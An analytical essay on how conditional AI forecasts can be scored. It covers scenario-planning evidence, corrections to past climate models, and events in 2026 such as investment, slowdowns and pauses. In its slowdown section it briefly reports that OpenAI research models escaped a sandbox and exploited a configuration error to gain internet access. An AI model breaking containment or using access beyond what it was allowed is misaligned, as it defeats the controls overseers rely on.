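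None of the four articles in the special issue compares organisations that use scenarios with similar ones that don't. One offers advice on using intuition, and another combines scenarios with financial models for valuing large investments. The other two examine what organisations did.

Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some described a definite change in investment, business model or risk management. The researchers concluded that many companies treat the exercise as "box-ticking". Public reports are better evidence than memories, but companies can leave out real changes or credit scenarios with changes they had already planned. A government that required AI companies to publish scenarios could face the same problem,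 because a company can comply without using the scenarios to make decisions.

González and Heracleous studied NASA's Johnson Space Center, where González had worked for more than three decades. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Senior managers, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios in 2006 and wrote their own. The centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist, and González and Heracleous trace these changes to the original scenarios.

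That may be right, and the scenario about partners looks perceptive now. But private spaceflight grew quickly in those years, so the centre would have had good reason to work with industry even if nobody had written about it in 2005. It is also hard to see what would have counted as failure. The researchers would have had a success if the managers had accepted the scenarios, and when the managers rejected them, the researchers still credited the scenarios with changing minds later.

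No field study has shown that scenarios caused better decisions. The transport workshops run by Phadnis and colleagues come closest, because they dealt with real investments, but they had no control group, and nobody will know for decades whether the experts' new judgments were better. Phadnis and colleagues say it is hard to find out whether scenarios improve decisions because companies rarely publicise how they plan, no two use scenarios in quite the same way, and results depend on much else besides the decision. An agency with many regional offices could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which offices use scenarios first and writing down beforehand what would count as a better decision.

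## Whether the assumptions have held

AI forecasters can also say in advance what would prove them right or wrong. For a conditional forecast, they have to do this for both the event and the condition, because the forecast is scored only if the condition held. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. Without a slowdown, the forecast's Brier score is 0.32 if the AI arrives by then and 0.72 if it doesn't. If somebody does slow AI down, the forecast is void, as it would be on Metaculus.

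This rule rewards honesty as long as someone other than the forecaster judges whether the condition held. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% gets the best average score by saying 60%, even though the answer affects that average less when the forecast might be void.

A vague condition removes the incentive, because the forecaster can excuse a miss by claiming that the condition failed. If p is the forecaster's real belief and e is the share of misses that they can excuse, the number that gives the best average score is:

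best report = p / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − e)]

A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely does best by saying 75% if they can excuse half of all misses, and 100% if they can excuse every miss.

### Two tests of old climate models

Often a condition is only partly met. Suppose a forecast assumes no pause in AI development, governments pause it for a month, and the forecast misses by a year. It is fairer to correct the forecast for the pause than to discard it or count all 12 months against it. The Bank of England made this kind of correction when it put actual energy prices into its old inflation forecast.

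Climate projections are conditional on future emissions, which depend on economies and politics that climate scientists cannot be expected to predict. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues judged 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with and without a correction for assumptions that did not hold.

The first test compared projected warming with observed warming from publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. This test measures how well a projection would have served someone who relied on it, so a wrong guess about emissions counts as an error.

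The second test measures the physics. It uses "forcing", the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The researchers estimated how much the temperature rose for each unit of forcing, both in the model and in reality, and multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

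On this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The extra passes hide a projection that moved the other way.

| | Consistent after correction | Inconsistent after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent on temperature** | 9 | 1 |
| **Inconsistent on temperature** | 5 | 2 |

One climate projection from 1970 looks less accurate once its forcing is corrected. Several models of that decade overestimated the warming from each unit of forcing because they left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. An AI forecaster who expects too little investment and too much progress per dollar could likewise get a date right because the errors cancel.

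The correction is unreliable when a projection's assumed forcing is far from what occurred. A 1988 model supplied three of the projections, each with a different path for emissions. Two passed after correction, but the third, which used the same physics and assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, still failed. Forecasters could similarly correct an AI timeline for a six-week pause but not for a ten-year ban. They also have no measure of the inputs to AI research as good as forcing is for the climate. Computing power and staff numbers are the obvious candidates, but AI companies keep much of that information private.

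### Investment

Investment has kept growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their 2026 plans, as Fortune reported them in October, total as much as $740 billion, about 80% more: roughly $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Not all of this is for AI, but a shortfall in spending can't explain the failure of a forecast that assumed continued growth.

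The spending has become harder to sustain. In October, The Next Web counted more than $3 trillion of commitments and reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Their businesses no longer bring in enough to cover what they invest, so they have to draw on savings, lenders or shareholders. Investors are still willing to pay, at least for now. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The strain matters a good deal for a forecast about 2035 but little for one about 2027, since companies have already ordered much of what they will use by 2027.

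### Slowdowns

The AI Futures Project used two wordings in 2026 for its condition about slowing AI down. That year's events affect the two differently, so whether anyone counts as having slowed AI down depends on the wording.

| Event in 2026 | What it held back | Going "as fast as is technically feasible" (August) | "No substantial deliberate slowdown" (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, June | Use of two finished models, for 18 days | Doubtful | Still met |
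| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | Still met | Still met |
| EU enforcement powers, August | Nothing so far | Still met | Still met |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October | One company's most advanced training | Broken | Probably still met |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, November | Part of one company's research | Broken | Depends on "substantial" |
| Internal models kept from the public | Releases | Still met | Still met |

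The US directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, but could keep its other models running. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's researchers lost a useful tool for two and a half weeks, which may have slowed them a little, but the order didn't stop them from training new models. A forecast conditional on no slowdown would therefore still apply, unless the forecaster had ruled out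 any interference at all.

The letter came from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. Lifland and colleagues report that the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Requesting these tools does not itself slow development, but it is a reason to consider a future slowdown more likely.

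EU restrictions are also only a possibility so far. Since 2 August the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some members of the LEAP panel had named these powers as the earliest plausible trigger for a government restriction, while others expected voluntary restraint by companies to replace government action. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer banned from selling a model in Europe could still train the next one, though with less revenue to pay for it.

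OpenAI did stop some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) suggests a narrower pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that training resumed on 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training.

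These pauses would void some forecasts if readers took the conditions literally. The 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* assumed that neither governments nor companies would slow development, and OpenAI's pause was deliberate. But that pause affected one company for a few weeks while others carried on. A forecaster who used it to excuse being wrong by a year would be reading the condition too broadly.

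Anthropic is the hardest case. On 30 November its chief executive rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for a slowdown (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait at least 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable.

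Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", Ortutay reports, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue, though he thought that figure slightly too low. But if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimate is not an independent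 check.

Six weeks can therefore be a substantial share of a company's lead but a trivial delay to the forecast event. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in March 2028, a defender of the November forecast could quote Amodei to argue that the condition had failed, while a critic could quote Lifland to argue that the forecast was wrong. The critic would have the better case, because a delay of about two and a half weeks can't explain an error of more than two months. The forecasters could have prevented this dispute by defining a substantial slowdown as one that delays the event by, say, three months.

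Amodei also wants a law imposing a 60-to-90-day waiting period on all frontier companies. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimate generously assumes that the law began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Such a law could make an otherwise correct forecast for late 2027 wrong, so it would be reasonable to say that it broke the condition. Some critics think even this is too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h near a cliff in fog, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85.

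The last entry in the table concerns release rather than development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to release such models at all. Withholding models, like a ban on releases, need not slow research, but it does affect forecasts about public models. A forecast of the best public model's score could be wrong because a company built a model that reached that score but did not release it. Some insiders also want to stop training new models entirely, which would clearly break the condition, but neither company has agreed to that.

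The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want limits, but neither plans to stop. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how difficult it would be for all the frontier developers to agree on a method. The assumption of no substantial slowdown has held through 2026, but it is riskier for 2027 than it was a year ago.

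### Disruptions

No war, chip shortage or power shortage has visibly delayed AI, and measured progress has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it unlikely that there has been a large interruption. Nvidia could hardly have doubled its revenue in a year if the supply of chips had broken down.

Shortages of chips and electricity may still have slowed companies down, and we can't tell from a rising trend by how much. But the rise does mean that any slowing effect was smaller than the effect of whatever was speeding AI up.

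A few years without a disruption are also weak evidence about the long-run risk. Three such years in a row would occur 94% of the time if the annual chance of a disruption were 2%, and 86% of the time if it were 5%, so observing them hardly helps to choose between the two rates. Yet the chance of at least one disruption by 2050 is about 38% at the lower rate and 71% at the higher one.

### How the forecasts did

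Investment kept growing and no serious obstacle arose, but most forecasters still underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed the past 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table gives some results from his review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Forecast | Made by | Expected | What happened |
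|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
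| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

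Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The mathematics forecast was by far the worst. The median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions that somebody had already solved and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

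Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to include in his review, so it isn't a systematic study, and the misses are not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the slower trend, and Todd often forecast a number halfway between the two. That one mistake affected his forecasts for several tests. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be closer to a high score than it appears.

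The AI Futures Project made the same kind of error with a far more detailed model. In August, that model gave November's AI-driven speed-up less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They looked for the fault in their model but could not settle on an explanation. The result is less surprising if METR's estimate is too high. *AI 2027* had erred in the opposite direction, but it had predicted much faster progress than most forecasts.

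Omitting disruptions can't explain why forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, because including them would have made the forecasts later and the errors larger. Likewise, OpenAI's pauses can explain why a forecast overestimated progress in 2026, but not why one underestimated it.

Many of these forecasts were unconditional, so a careful forecaster on the LEAP panel should have allowed for disruptions. When none occurs, events should run slightly ahead of the median. If there was a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent a high score, the unconditional median would equal the 44th percentile of the forecast without disruptions, instead of the 50th. That shift is too small to lower an expectation of 94% on FrontierMath to 32%.

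Investment is a more plausible excuse. If companies spent more than a forecaster assumed, as Halstead expected for the August model, part of the error came from that assumption rather than from the forecaster's understanding of AI. A test like the second one for climate models would show how much of the recent error came from misjudging spending and how much from misjudging what the spending would buy. Todd's comparison, like the first climate test, can't separate the two.

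### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If the November forecast had no condition, it could turn out wrong because people believed it and heeded the authors' call for a pause. A forecast that prevents the event it predicts is called self-defeating.

Fast progress has already led to some restraint. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace", and the first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But he was reacting to progress he could see, and there is no sign that a published timeline changed his mind. The effect of forecasts themselves is harder to establish, and they can also speed up development. A company that believes its rivals will have a superhuman AI researcher in a year may decide to hurry.

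An unconditional forecaster can sometimes account for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is half the probability the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 48%, the chance of a slowdown is 24%, and the chance of the event is 76% × 60% + 24% × 10%, which is 48%, matching the forecast.

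A forecast that people react to can be accurate only if their reaction changes gradually as the published number rises. If governments always impose a slowdown when the number is above 40%, and never otherwise, no number is accurate. Any number above 40% lowers the true chance to 10%, and any other number leaves it at 60%.

A conditional forecast avoids the problem, as in Abaluck's plan, because the forecaster doesn't have to predict how readers will react.

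If a warning leads to a pause, it can never be tested. The forecaster will say that the pause came just in time, critics will say that there was never any danger, and the absence of a superhuman AI researcher is consistent with both claims.

Forecasters also face a smaller expected penalty for exaggerating when the condition is unlikely to hold. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% but reports 90% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.18 if the condition is certain to hold, but by only 0.018 if it has a 10% chance of holding. Anyone who wants a pause and expects to get one therefore loses little in score by overstating the danger without one.

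The scores that forecasts do receive may also be misleading if governments act mainly when AI is advancing fast. Suppose AI advances fast in half of all possible futures, where the forecast event has a 90% chance if nobody intervenes, and slowly in the other half, where it has a 30% chance. If nobody ever intervened, the event would happen 60% of the time. Now suppose governments impose a slowdown in 80% of the fast futures and none of the slow ones. The event then happens in only 40% of the futures without a slowdown, because AI advances slowly in most of those. A forecaster who correctly gave the event a 60% chance if nobody intervened would look overconfident.

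Forecasters can recover some testability by also predicting things that can be measured before a slowdown is likely. The AI Futures Project did this with its August model, perhaps unintentionally. The model's main forecast, the arrival of the automated coder, may never get a fair test, but the model also implied a probability for the speed-up in November. METR's estimate tested that probability in less than three months, while the condition still broadly held.
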